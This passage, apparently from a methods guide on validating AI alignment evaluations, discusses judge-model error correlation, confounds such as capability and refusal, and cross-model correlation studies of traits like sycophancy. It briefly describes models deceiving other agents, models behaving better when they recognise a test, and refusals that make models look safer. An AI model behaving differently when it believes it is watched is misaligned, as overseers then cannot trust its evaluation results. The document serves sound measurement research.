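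sensitivity = 0.24 + 0.28 × √(0.80 / 0.20) = 0.80

false positive rate = 0.24 − 0.28 × √(0.20 / 0.80) = 0.10

The prevalence of 0.20 comes from how often all three judges flag the same transcript, relative to how often pairs of them do. Pepe and Janes say they have no intuitive explanation for this.

Now suppose that the judges have the same accuracy but share all their errors. They agree on every transcript, flagging 2,400 and passing 7,600. Of the 2,400, 1,600 are sycophantic, so three positives make sycophancy 67% likely, the same as one positive would. Latent class analysis fits these data exactly, but it estimates that the prevalence is 24% and that all three judges are perfect, even though they missed 400 sycophantic transcripts.

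### Comparisons with known answers

Real tests usually share only some of their errors, but the estimates can still be badly wrong. Pepe and Janes had results from three hearing tests on 666 subjects whose true hearing status was known:

| Hearing test | False positives, estimated | False positives, actual | False negatives, estimated | False negatives, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
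| 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |

Latent class analysis estimated the prevalence of hearing impairment at 54%, but the true prevalence was 42%. It also estimated that anyone who failed two or more tests had at least a 78% chance of being impaired. Diagnosing impairment in everyone who failed two or more tests would have misclassified 42% of the unimpaired and 30% of the impaired. A statistical test using people's true hearing status clearly rejected conditional independence, but nobody could have run that test with only the three test results.

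This happened in a survey of 954 University of Maryland graduates. Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau asked them in three different ways whether they had ever received a failing or near-failing grade, then checked their answers against university records. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) compares the latent class estimates with the records. Latent class analysis estimated that two of the questions missed only 2.1% and 1.2% of people with such a grade, but they actually missed 26.2% and 25.0%.

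People who deny a bad grade however the question is worded give the same answers as people who never had one, so the analysis puts both groups in the same class and records no error. Spencer builds on a proof by Uebersax that, under fairly broad conditions, tests appear at least as accurate when compared with the classes an analysis constructs as when compared with the truth. Similarly, if flattery were so subtle that every judge model missed it, the estimates would not count those misses as errors.

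### Judge panels and deception detectors

The errors of judge models do seem to be strongly correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

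9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

By the same formula, a panel of three such judges counts as about 1.7 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the pairs, compared with less than one pair in the whole set expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would be expected to reach 99.99%. Dawid and Skene's method and a simpler weighting scheme closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of an independent panel, even when Kohli supplied the correct answers.

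Differences in difficulty between sentence pairs explain little of the correlation. When Kohli shuffled the errors among pairs of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell to 0.06. A stronger objection is that some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. But people can also dispute labels for sycophancy, so there is no obvious reason to expect errors to be more independent there.

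*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives shared training data, model families and later training as reasons to expect dependence. Judges may also miss the same things. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims. At a matched setting, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of edits that should have made no difference, but changed it after 31.9% of edits that human annotators had confirmed should change it. All seven were better at noticing when an edit made a claim broader than when it made the claim more confident. A panel of these judges would often agree because none had noticed the change.

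*Four Bridges* (2026) tests whether AI agents deceive one another in a game. Its three judge models gave the same classification in 346 of 392 cases. That much agreement implies that each judge was right about 96% of the time if their errors were independent, but their accuracy could be much lower if they shared errors. Three people checked 24 of the runs, but their agreement with one another was only 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, a level *Four Bridges* calls tentative.

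In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), three further models labeled 600 responses, and the two strongest agreed at 0.80 on a similar scale. The paper adds that "agreement between judges is not accuracy", because nobody knows which responses were truly deceptive.

Errors in training labels can carry over to a deception detector trained on them. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes, classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect deception. Claude Fable 5 reread random samples to audit the training labels, and the paper estimated from Fable's disagreements that 0.74% of the labels were wrong. The sampling was careful, so the figure is a good estimate of how often Fable would disagree with the labels, but it excludes any mistake that Fable would repeat.

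### Models of dependence that fit equally well

One response is to include the dependence in the statistical model, and four or more judges provide enough data to try this. One option is to assume that every transcript has a hidden quality, such as a warm tone, that pushes all the judges towards the same label. Another is to assume that some transcripts are so clear that every judge labels them correctly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) proposes a version of this approach for repeated answers from the same language model, which are also correlated.

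The hidden quality and the clear cases each explain why judges are unanimous more often than independence predicts. But unanimous judges are right if the cases are clear, whereas they may all be wrong if a warm tone has influenced them. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that choosing the wrong form of dependence biases the estimates of accuracy and prevalence, and that with few tests, measures of fit may not reveal which form is right. According to *Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021), identifying the right form is typically very hard with ten tests or fewer.

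Pepe and Janes's working paper cautions against latent class analysis in general. The published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), is milder and asks analysts to justify their assumptions about dependence with a clear definition of the disease and knowledge of how the tests work. This standard is reasonable but hard to meet for judge models, because people know much less about why a judge model makes mistakes than about why a blood test does.

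### Verify a few cases

The most effective remedy is to establish the truth for a small sample. According to NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, Albert and Dodd later found that verifying even a small percentage of cases makes the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. Koukounari and colleagues, who study diagnostic tests for a parasitic disease, consider such verification necessary when the disease is rare. Many dangerous propensities are also rare, so their advice applies to tests of AI propensities too.

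Testers tend to have humans review the transcripts that judges disagree about. This settles those labels but reveals nothing about errors the judges share, because those are in the unanimous labels. In the worked example, suppose that a careful reader checks 50 transcripts flagged by all three judges. All or nearly all will be sycophantic if the judges' errors are independent, but only about 33 will be if the judges share all their errors. The reader could therefore distinguish these two cases in an afternoon, whereas the labels alone might never do so. Shared misses take longer to find. Among 200 transcripts that all three judges passed, the reader should find at most one that is sycophantic if errors are independent, and about ten if the judges share them.

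The sample should be random, with known chances of selection, so that the tester can combine it with the remaining data. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends this, as well as reporting a range instead of a single corrected figure for any agent that the verified cases do not cover.

Human readers also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a tester who treats human labels as the truth measures only how well the judge agrees with people. If the tester knows the readers' error rates, a formula can correct for their errors, but it assumes that people and judges err independently. This assumption fails if the same polished answer persuades both the reader and the judge. Testers can reduce this problem by giving the reader information that the judge lacked, such as the model's answer to the same question before the user objected.

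### Use indicators that fail differently

A tester can also choose indicators that are unlikely to make the same errors. For sycophancy, one might be a judge model's label, another a program that compares the model's answers before and after an objection, and a third the opinion of subject experts. An unusually warm tone could mislead the judge without affecting the program, which might in turn err on an ambiguous question that wouldn't mislead the experts. On Kohli's figures, adding six judge models to a panel of three would provide only half an independent vote, so one indicator of a different kind is probably a better use of the money.

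*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026) proposes a test that needs no second indicator. A model writes a new text from the label alone, and the label passes if the new text resembles the original. Preliminary checks confirm that the model can recover its own labels and that different labels produce different texts. Hansen thinks the errors that could still pass are unlikely, which is plausible for labels of positive and negative news but less plausible for sycophancy. A model that confuses flattery with warmth would label a warm text as sycophantic and then write a warm text when asked for a sycophantic one, so the label would pass.

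### Vary the assumption

If verification is impossible, a tester can at least show how much the answer depends on the assumption. In the three-test example with an observed r12 of 0.62, the tester can subtract different amounts for the shared judge and recalculate the loadings:

| Assumed effect of the shared judge on r12 | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
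| 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

Test 1 comes out best in every row, so that ranking is fairly safe. Whether test 2 is better than test 3 depends on how much the shared judge contributed. Publishing only the figures 0.73 and 0.41 would have hidden this dependence.

Some conclusions need no assumption about dependence. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) examines which accuracies are logically possible given how often classifiers agree and disagree. If two judges give opposite yes-or-no labels to 20% of transcripts, one of them must be wrong each time, so they can't both be more than 90% accurate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses similar reasoning to detect bad judges, and allows for correlated errors. But such an alarm depends on disagreement, so judges that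 always make the same mistakes would never set it off.

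## Rule out other common causes

Suppose that two sycophancy tests correlate at 0.54 across 24 models. The correlation need not come from sycophancy. More capable models may do better on both tests, or both tests may use a judge model that misclassifies the same polite phrases as flattery. Adding more tests of the same kind will not rule out these explanations, because a single factor can fit all the correlations without being sycophancy. The tester has to identify other causes that the tests could share and measure how much of the correlation each one explains.

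### The common-cause principle

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, set out the reasoning behind such checks in *The Direction of Time* (1956). If two events happen together more often than they would if they were independent, either one causes the other or some earlier factor causes both. If an earlier factor fully explains the correlation, the correlation disappears among cases where that factor is the same.

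The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) describes Reichenbach's example of a theatre troupe. The leading man and the leading lady each fall ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. The two usually eat together, and on 10% of nights their food is tainted. On those nights each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill, so both fall ill 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). On other nights each has a 10% chance, so both fall ill 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Anyone who knows whether the food was tainted therefore learns nothing more about one actor's health from the other's.

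If two sycophancy tests correlate only because both depend on capability, their scores should be uncorrelated among equally capable models. If a correlation remains, it has another cause. That cause could be sycophancy, but it could also be a judge that both tests share, because comparing equally capable models removes only the correlation due to capability.

Controlling for a variable can make a correlation disappear even if the variable didn't cause it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* points out. For example, controlling for models' release dates could remove a correlation between their scores if the dates closely tracked capability, even though release dates don't affect the scores.

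Events can correlate because they overlap, even if no common cause explains the correlation. For example, a dart that hits the inner circle of a target also hits the larger circle around it. Similarly, two sycophancy scores that count some of the same responses will correlate, so the tester should remove the overlap before looking for causes.

### Three explanations of a general factor

Psychologists have argued about a problem of this kind for more than a century. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman attributed this to a single factor, general intelligence or *g*. van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare his explanation with two others. The table gives an invented set-up for each in which three tests all correlate at 0.50:

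| Explanation | How it works | Set-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One underlying cause | A single attribute raises every score | Each test has a loading of 0.71 on the attribute |
| Sampling | Each test draws on many small, unrelated causes | Each test draws on 50 of 100 equally important causes, and each pair of tests shares 25 |
| Mutual reinforcement | Separate attributes raise one another | Each of three attributes gains 0.2 units for every unit of each of the others |

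Godfrey Thomson proposed the sampling explanation in 1916. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, he gave every small cause an equal chance of entering any test and argued that *g* was unnecessary to explain the correlations. On this account, tests correlate because each draws on several mental processes, some of which other tests also use. If psychologists could write tests that shared no mental processes, the correlations would vanish.

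van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed mutual reinforcement, or mutualism, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). They borrowed equations that ecologists use for species that help one another to grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason, for example, and better reasoning makes it easier to learn words. In their simulations each ability has its own limit, and the limits are unrelated, so there is no single source of the differences between people. The abilities still end up positively correlated.

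The three set-ups in the table produce the same correlations, so no analysis of the correlations can show which one is right. Van der Maas and colleagues show this more generally for two of the explanations, since a one-factor model with equal loadings and a mutualism model with equal interactions imply exactly the same covariance matrix.

Psychiatrists have a similar dispute. People with one mental disorder often have others, and the correlations between broad groups of disorders are about 0.5 to 0.6, according to *Beyond the p factor*. *The p Factor* (Caspi, Houts and colleagues, 2014) analysed 20 years of data from the Dunedin study in New Zealand, which followed people from adolescence to midlife. At first, three factors explained the disorders: one for problems such as anxiety and depression, one for disruptive behaviour and addiction, and one for disordered thought. A single general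 dimension, called *p*, explained them better.

People with higher *p* scores had more impaired lives, more mental disorder in their families and worse childhoods, so the score correlates with more than symptoms. But psychiatrists still disagree about what it represents. *Defining the p-factor* (Southward, Cheavens and Coccaro, 2023) lists five theories, including a tendency to negative emotion, impulsive reactions to emotion, and impairment itself. Better statistics are unlikely to settle this, because *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)* (Caspi, Houts and colleagues, 2023) found that *p* performed similarly across the different ways of modelling it.

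Borsboom and Cramer's network theory of mental disorders is the psychiatric counterpart of mutualism. *A Network Perspective on the Comorbidity of Personality Disorders and Mental Disorders* describes one of Borsboom's examples, in which someone has a panic attack in public, worries about having another, starts to avoid public places, and eventually stays at home. That person now has symptoms of both panic disorder and agoraphobia, but the symptoms of panic disorder led to those of agoraphobia.

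One table of correlations can't separate the explanations, but following people over time can help. If mutualism is right, people with larger vocabularies should later gain more in reasoning, and people who reason better should later gain more vocabulary. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit et al., 2017) found both patterns in 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about 18 months apart. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found them again in 227 children aged 6 to 8. Its simulations, with samples of the same size, showed that the study would almost certainly have favoured a rival explanation if one had been true.

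The effects of damage can also help distinguish between explanations. Critics of the sampling explanation object that it predicts general impairment after brain damage, whereas real injuries sometimes impair only one narrow ability. Van der Maas and colleagues are unsure how robust this evidence is, and say all three explanations may be partly right.

A general factor of misalignment in language models could also arise in any of these ways. Models might differ in a single disposition to disregard what people want. Developers might train models on hundreds of separate exercises, each of which improves several test scores. Or one bad habit might lead to another, since a model that learns to flatter has to say false things. Testers have better tools than psychologists do, because a developer can save copies of a model throughout training and check whether flattery rises before dishonesty. Until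 somebody does this, it is safer to treat a general misalignment score as an index that summarises test results without causing them, just as an economic index summarises how companies are doing without causing any company to do well.

### Rivals for language models

Six rivals deserve a check before a tester attributes a correlation to the intended trait:

| Rival | Sign that it is at work | Remedy |
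| --- | --- | --- |
| General capability | Scores follow results on unrelated capability tests | Compare equally capable models, or use a score that excludes accuracy |
| The developer's overall investment in safety training | Tests correlate across developers but not among one developer's models | Compare models from the same developer |
| A shared judge model | The correlation falls when a different kind of judge rescores one test | Use separate judges, and edit transcripts to see what changes the verdict |
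| Item format | Models change rank when the same content appears in another format | Mix formats, and reverse half the items |
| A general tendency to refuse | Scores follow refusals of harmless requests | Count refusals separately |
| Evaluation awareness | The correlation is weaker on prompts that models do not recognise as tests | Use real conversations, or remove the cues |

These signs are not conclusive. For example, more capable models may more often recognise that they are being tested, so a score that correlates with capability may depend on evaluation awareness instead.

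### Capability and safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks follow capability in 26 chat models. They took the models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them on the same scale. They then found the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. It accounted for 70.8% of the variance, and a model's position on it served as its capability score. Finally, they correlated the models' rank on capability with their rank on each safety benchmark, after reversing some benchmarks so that a higher score always meant a safer model:

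| Benchmark | A high scorer | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

If a component accounts for 70.8% of the variance, a typical capability benchmark correlates with it at about 0.84, the square root of 0.708. ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlate with it at close to that level, so they behave almost like two more capability tests. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. Such benchmarks make it easy to present capability gains as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

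You can't reliably tell from a benchmark's name whether it has this problem. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlate with capability at 0.77 on questions that give enough information to answer, but at −0.37 on questions that don't. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that tests of moral knowledge correlate more with capability than tests of propensities do, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation.

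They also describe MACHIAVELLI's correlation as low, because they count anything below 0.40 as low, including negative values. That makes sense for their purpose, since a developer cannot raise this score just by building a more capable model. For validation, though, a strong negative correlation is as much of a problem as a positive one. If capability were the only thing connecting two tests, they would correlate at roughly the product of their correlations with it:

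- TruthfulQA and ETHICS: 0.81 × 0.82 = 0.67
- MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy: −0.50 × −0.67 = 0.33
- TruthfulQA and Sycophancy: 0.81 × −0.67 = −0.54

An analyst might take the correlation of 0.33 as evidence that power-seeking and sycophancy have a common cause. The correlation of −0.54 is harder to explain, because most theories imply that truthful models should flatter less. So capability can hide a real relation between traits as well as create a false one.

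These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the models, which include Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, are far behind current ones, and new training methods can change how a trait relates to capability. Ren and colleagues recommend remeasuring the correlations as methods change. The figures were also imprecise: with 26 models, the 95% interval around −0.50 runs from about −0.74 to −0.14.

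Sometimes a tester can remove the effect of capability by changing how the test is scored. Ren and colleagues give the example of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also depends on accuracy and has a 0.96 correlation with it. A measure of calibration error alone has a correlation with accuracy of only 0.20. Similarly, a sycophancy tester could score only the questions a model answered correctly before the user objected, so that models don't look more sycophantic just because they know less.

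### Partial correlation

If the score can't be changed, the tester can adjust for capability statistically. A partial correlation estimates how strongly two scores would correlate among models with the same value on a third. For tests 1 and 2 and capability *c*, the formula is:

partial correlation = (r12 − r1c × r2c) / √((1 − r1c²) × (1 − r2c²))

Suppose that the two sycophancy tests from the start of this section, which correlate at 0.54, each correlate with capability at 0.60. Capability then accounts for 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 of the 0.54, and the partial correlation is:

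(0.54 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.28

With 24 models, the 95% interval around 0.28 runs from about −0.15 to 0.62. The tests may therefore have nothing in common besides capability, or they may be more strongly related than they first appeared. If the estimate stayed at 0.28, the interval would exclude zero only with about 50 models or more.

The adjustment also fails if the capability score is inaccurate. Suppose that capability explains the 0.54 entirely, so that each test correlates with true capability at √0.54 = 0.73. If the tester's capability score has a reliability of 0.8, each test will correlate with that score at only 0.73 × √0.8 = 0.66. The partial correlation is then:

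(0.54 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43) = 0.19

The correct value is zero. Testing more models makes the problem worse because the interval narrows around 0.19. Once the interval excludes zero, the tester wrongly concludes that the tests share something besides capability.

The same error could account for the 0.28 in the previous example. If the capability score had a reliability of 0.9, the corrected partial correlation would be 0.23. At 0.8 it would be 0.16, and at 0.67 it would be zero. A score based on 12 benchmarks may be more reliable than that, but it can still measure the wrong ability, which affects the partial correlation in the same way as unreliability. For example, if sycophancy depends on guessing what a user wants to hear, a score based on mathematics and medicine will only partly capture the relevant capability.

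### Removing the trait by mistake

Adjustment can also remove real differences in the trait. Suppose some developers have better data and train more carefully, which makes their models both more capable and less sycophantic. Resistance to flattery then correlates with capability across models at, say, 0.82. Suppose also that both tests are good, in that capability has no effect on their scores and each has a loading of 0.73 on resistance to flattery.

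The tests will then correlate with each other at 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.54 and with capability at 0.73 × 0.82 = 0.60. These are the same correlations as in the first example, so the partial correlation is again 0.28. But here the trait accounts for all of the 0.54 correlation, and adjusting for capability removes two-thirds of the trait's variation.

The three correlations are therefore compatible with a test that measures capability and a little sycophancy, only sycophancy, or only capability (if the capability score is a poor enough measure of capability). Ren and colleagues treat a high correlation with capability as a sign that a benchmark probably measures capability, but they accept that it might measure a real safety property that improves as models become more capable. Their correlations alone can't distinguish between these two explanations.

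A tester should report the figure both with and without adjustment for capability, then look for models that differ in the trait but not in capability. Several versions of one model with different later training may differ in sycophancy while being almost equally capable. If both tests still rank these versions alike, capability doesn't explain the agreement. Large studies that adjust for capability across dozens of unrelated models still leave unclear whether capability or the trait explains the agreement, and so do general factors. According to Sakhawat and colleagues, Kearns found that simple factor models of benchmark scores tend to reflect model size rather than specific capabilities.

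### Investment by developers

Some developers spend more on safety training than others. A careful developer might use one set of exercises to reduce flattery and another to stop its models from using tools without permission, while a careless one uses neither. The careful developer's models will do better on tests of both behaviours, so the test scores will correlate even if the behaviours are unrelated within each model. This is close to Thomson's explanation, with training exercises as the small causes.

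Suppose that developers' investment accounts for half of the variation in each test's scores, and that the remaining variation in one test is unrelated to that in the other. The scores will correlate at 0.50 overall, but at zero among models from the same developer. Comparing only models from the same developer rules out investment as the explanation, but it also discards any real differences in sycophancy between developers, just as adjusting for capability can. It also leaves less data, since a study with 24 models split evenly among six developers has only four models to compare within each. Even the unadjusted correlation in such a study depends heavily on what six companies happened to do.

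### What moves a judge's verdict

Two tests with the same judge can correlate because of the judge's errors. A tester can find those errors by editing transcripts and seeing which edits change the judge's verdict. Chen and colleagues did this in their study of seven judges and scientific overclaiming. Three people had labelled 478 edits without knowing which version of a claim was the original, and pairs of them agreed 85% of the time on average.

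A judge that gave every text the same verdict would be perfectly consistent, so consistency has to be interpreted alongside sensitivity to real changes. Llama 4 Scout kept its verdict after 97.9% of edits that should not have affected it, but changed it after only 9.3% of edits that should have. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive of the seven judges, yet it kept its verdict after 44% of the edits that should have changed it. The judges changed their verdicts after 45% of edits that strengthened a quantifier (such as "some" to "most"), but after only 21% of those that removed a hedge such as "may".

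Checking the judge against a public set of labels may not reveal a preference for surface features. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to predict the preferred answer in four sets of paired answers, using only features such as length and punctuation. The programs were right for 55% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best on MT-Bench, whose labels come from human votes. A judge could therefore agree with such labels fairly often by preferring a certain length or layout.

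The study used small edits to scientific claims, so its percentages may not apply to sycophancy, but its method is easy to adapt. A tester can take a reply that politely corrects the user and write two edited versions, one that is warmer but keeps the correction and one that keeps the tone but drops the correction. A judge of sycophancy should change its verdict only for the second version. If it changes its verdict only for the first, it is measuring warmth.

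### Item format

Tendencies such as agreeing with statements or choosing the first option affect a model's results on all tests in the same format. Sakhawat and colleagues cite work by Hida and colleagues in which the wording of the instructions and the choice of worked examples could completely reverse models' rankings on social bias. If two tests use the same instructions, their results may agree mainly for that reason.

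The tester can word half the items in a questionnaire so that agreement indicates the trait and half so that disagreement does. A model that agrees with everything will then get a middling score. Shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions has a similar effect.

Such a correction is worth checking. RewardBench, a collection of paired answers used to test models that score text, limits the length of the preferred answers so that longer answers won't have an advantage. Chen and colleagues found that the shorter answer was now the correct choice in 59.7% of pairs, so the limit had reversed the bias instead of removing it.

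### Refusal

A model that refuses a request can't flatter or lie in response to it. If a test counts refusals as good behaviour, a cautious model will look safe on every trait. Suppose two models each give a dishonest answer to 30% of the questions they answer, but one refuses 10% of questions and the other refuses 50%. Their dishonesty scores will be 27% and 15%. The same thing will happen on a sycophancy test, so the two tests will correlate across models that differ only in how often they refuse.

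Leaving refusals out of the calculation gives both models the correct score of 30% only if they refuse questions at random. If the second model mostly refuses the questions on which it would have lied, its remaining answers will make it look more honest than it is. A better solution is to write prompts that models almost never refuse. This may not be possible for power-seeking, because declining to take control of a system can be the behaviour that the test is meant to detect. Adjusting for refusal would then remove part of the trait from the score.

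### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better because of it. If models differ in how often this happens, their scores on tests of unrelated traits will correlate. Suppose each of many models recognises the same share of prompts in two tests, and this share is spread evenly between 10% and 90% across models. The models never misbehave on prompts they recognise. On the rest, they misbehave 20% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across models, and a model's rate on one test is unrelated to its rate on the other. The two tests will still correlate at about 0.74, because the models differ much more in how often they recognise prompts than in how often they misbehave on the rest.

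The effect weakens again if all models recognise nearly every test, but then the scores contain little information about how the models behave elsewhere. Some models may already be close to this point. GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all conventional evaluations when OpenAI's researchers asked it to, though it may not do so unprompted, and recognising a test may not change how it acts.

To check how much of a correlation comes from models' reactions to being tested, testers can give models two versions of each task, one with obvious signs of a test (such as a fictional company name) and one built from real files and conversations. If two sycophancy tests correlate at 0.54 on the first version and 0.10 on the second, most of the first correlation probably came from those reactions. This is better than asking each model whether it thought it was being tested and adjusting for the answers, because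 a model may notice a test without mentioning it. The partial correlation would then still include some of the effect of awareness.

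## Correlate scores across models and judge the result

Two 2026 studies measured how strongly tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as people want it to) correlate with each other across AI models. One found an average correlation of 0.54 and the other 0.107. If the first figure holds generally, testers can predict a good deal about a model's power-seeking from its honesty, whereas if the second does, they need to test the two traits separately. But the size of a correlation also depends on which models the testers sample, how closely those models are related, and how much random error the scores contain.

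### What the cases are

A correlation needs a set of cases that differ from one another. For language models, the tester can choose among several kinds:

| Cases | What a correlation shows | What can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different models | Whether models that score high on one test score high on the other | Models also differ in capability, age and developer |
| Checkpoints (copies of one model saved during training) | Whether two scores change together as training goes on | Unrelated scores may both rise with more training |
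| Personas that a prompt gives to one model | Whether an instruction that changes one score also changes the other | The model may just be playing a character consistently |
| Individual prompts | Whether situations that bring out one behaviour bring out the other | Some prompts are harder in every respect |

With checkpoints, the tester can reduce the problem by correlating the changes from each checkpoint to the next instead of the scores themselves.

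A correlation across models need not hold within any of them. Suppose that a tester measures how often three models flatter people and how often they are needlessly harsh, first with an instruction to be blunt and then with an instruction to be warm:

| | Flattery when blunt | Harshness when blunt | Flattery when warm | Harshness when warm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 5% | 15% | 15% | 5% |
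| Model B | 15% | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| Model C | 25% | 35% | 35% | 25% |

If the tester averages each model's rates over the two instructions, flattery and harshness correlate perfectly across the models, perhaps because A's developer trained it more carefully in both respects. Within each model the correlation is negative, because the warm instruction raises flattery and lowers harshness by the same amount. Pooling all six pairs of rates gives a correlation of 0.45, which matches neither pattern. A company choosing between models needs the correlation across models, while one rewriting the instructions for a model it has already chosen needs the correlation within that model.

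### Models from the same developer

The usual formulas for the error in a correlation assume that the cases are independent. Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, and sometimes a parent model, so a second model from that developer adds less information than a model from a different developer.

For two tests with no real relation to each other, the number of independent models that a sample is worth is roughly:

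number of models / (1 + siblings × *a* × *b*)

Here *siblings* is the average number of other models in the sample from the same developer, and *a* and *b* are the shares of each test's variance that lie between developers. If six developers contribute four models each and half of the variance in each test lies between developers, the effective sample size is 24 / (1 + 3 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 14 models.

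A tester can allow for this with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole families of models at random, with replacement, and recalculates the correlation each time. The spread of the results shows how much the correlation depends on which families were in the sample. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* uses this method for its 53 models from 31 families.

### Noise and ceilings

If two traits correlate at 0.70 and their tests have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the earlier formula for measurement error gives a correlation between test scores of only 0.70 × √(0.6 × 0.5) = 0.38. Dividing 0.38 by the same square root recovers the 0.70 but also widens the confidence interval. With 24 models, the 95% interval around 0.38 runs from −0.03 to 0.68, and the corrected interval runs from −0.05 to 1.24. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the corrected interval rules out very little.

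The reliabilities must come from a similar set of models, because reliability falls when models differ less. Suppose a test has a random error of 0.3 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the reliability is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.09) = 0.80. If nearly every model scores near the maximum, the standard deviation might be only 0.15, which cuts the reliability to 0.20. The test's correlation with a second test with reliability 0.80 would then fall from 0.56 to 0.28, even if the traits still correlated at 0.70. A low correlation between two tests that most models pass is therefore poor evidence that the traits are separate.

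### Testing for a common dimension

Dozens of tests produce hundreds of correlations, so analysts often summarise them with the first principal component, which Ren and colleagues used to score capability. If every test has a variance of 1, the component's share of the total variance is its eigenvalue (its own variance) divided by the number of tests.

If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*. For three tests that correlate at 0.50, it is 2, so the first component accounts for 67% of the variance. But the first component will account for a sizeable share of the variance even in random numbers, because it is the combination of scores that varies most. Scores from 13 models can vary in only 12 independent directions, so the first component must account for at least a twelfth of the variance, and usually much more.

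Two similar methods estimate how large a component chance would produce. In John Horn's parallel analysis, a computer repeatedly generates random scores for the same number of models and tests. The analyst keeps a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds, say, 95% of those from the random data. For a permutation null, the computer instead shuffles the real scores among the models, separately for each test. This breaks any link between tests but preserves each test's distribution of scores, including any cluster near the maximum.

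Either method can show that the tests are probably not all unrelated. This tells us little, given Meehl's argument that nearly everything correlates. Capability or a shared judge would produce the same result as easily as a shared trait. Both methods also treat the models as independent, so they underestimate how large a result can arise by chance when the models are closely related.

### Thirty-seven behaviours from one set of scenarios

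The correlation of 0.54 comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which tested 24 models from nine providers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, from sycophancy to the handling of private data. In one scenario, a user wants help with financial projections for a business that spends $150 to win a customer who will pay $60 in total. If the model objects, the user points out that Uber lost money for years, and later claims to have startup experience. Claude Opus 4.5 scored all the conversations from 1 to 5, with higher scores for better behaviour.

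Of the 666 correlations between pairs of behaviours, 95.3% were positive. The first component accounted for 60.2% of the variance and the second for only 7.8%. The first eigenvalue was 22.28, far above the threshold of 5.34 from parallel analysis. All the behaviours except self-preservation loaded positively on the first component. Petrova and Burden conclude that alignment is a unified construct, comparable to general intelligence in people.

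Chance does not plausibly explain the large first eigenvalue, even though the models are related. Differences between providers account for about 78% of the variance in the models' overall scores, after allowing for the small number of models from each. If scores on two unrelated tests clustered this strongly by provider, the 24 models would provide only about as much information as ten independent ones. The threshold for the first eigenvalue would then rise to roughly 10, still less than half the observed value.

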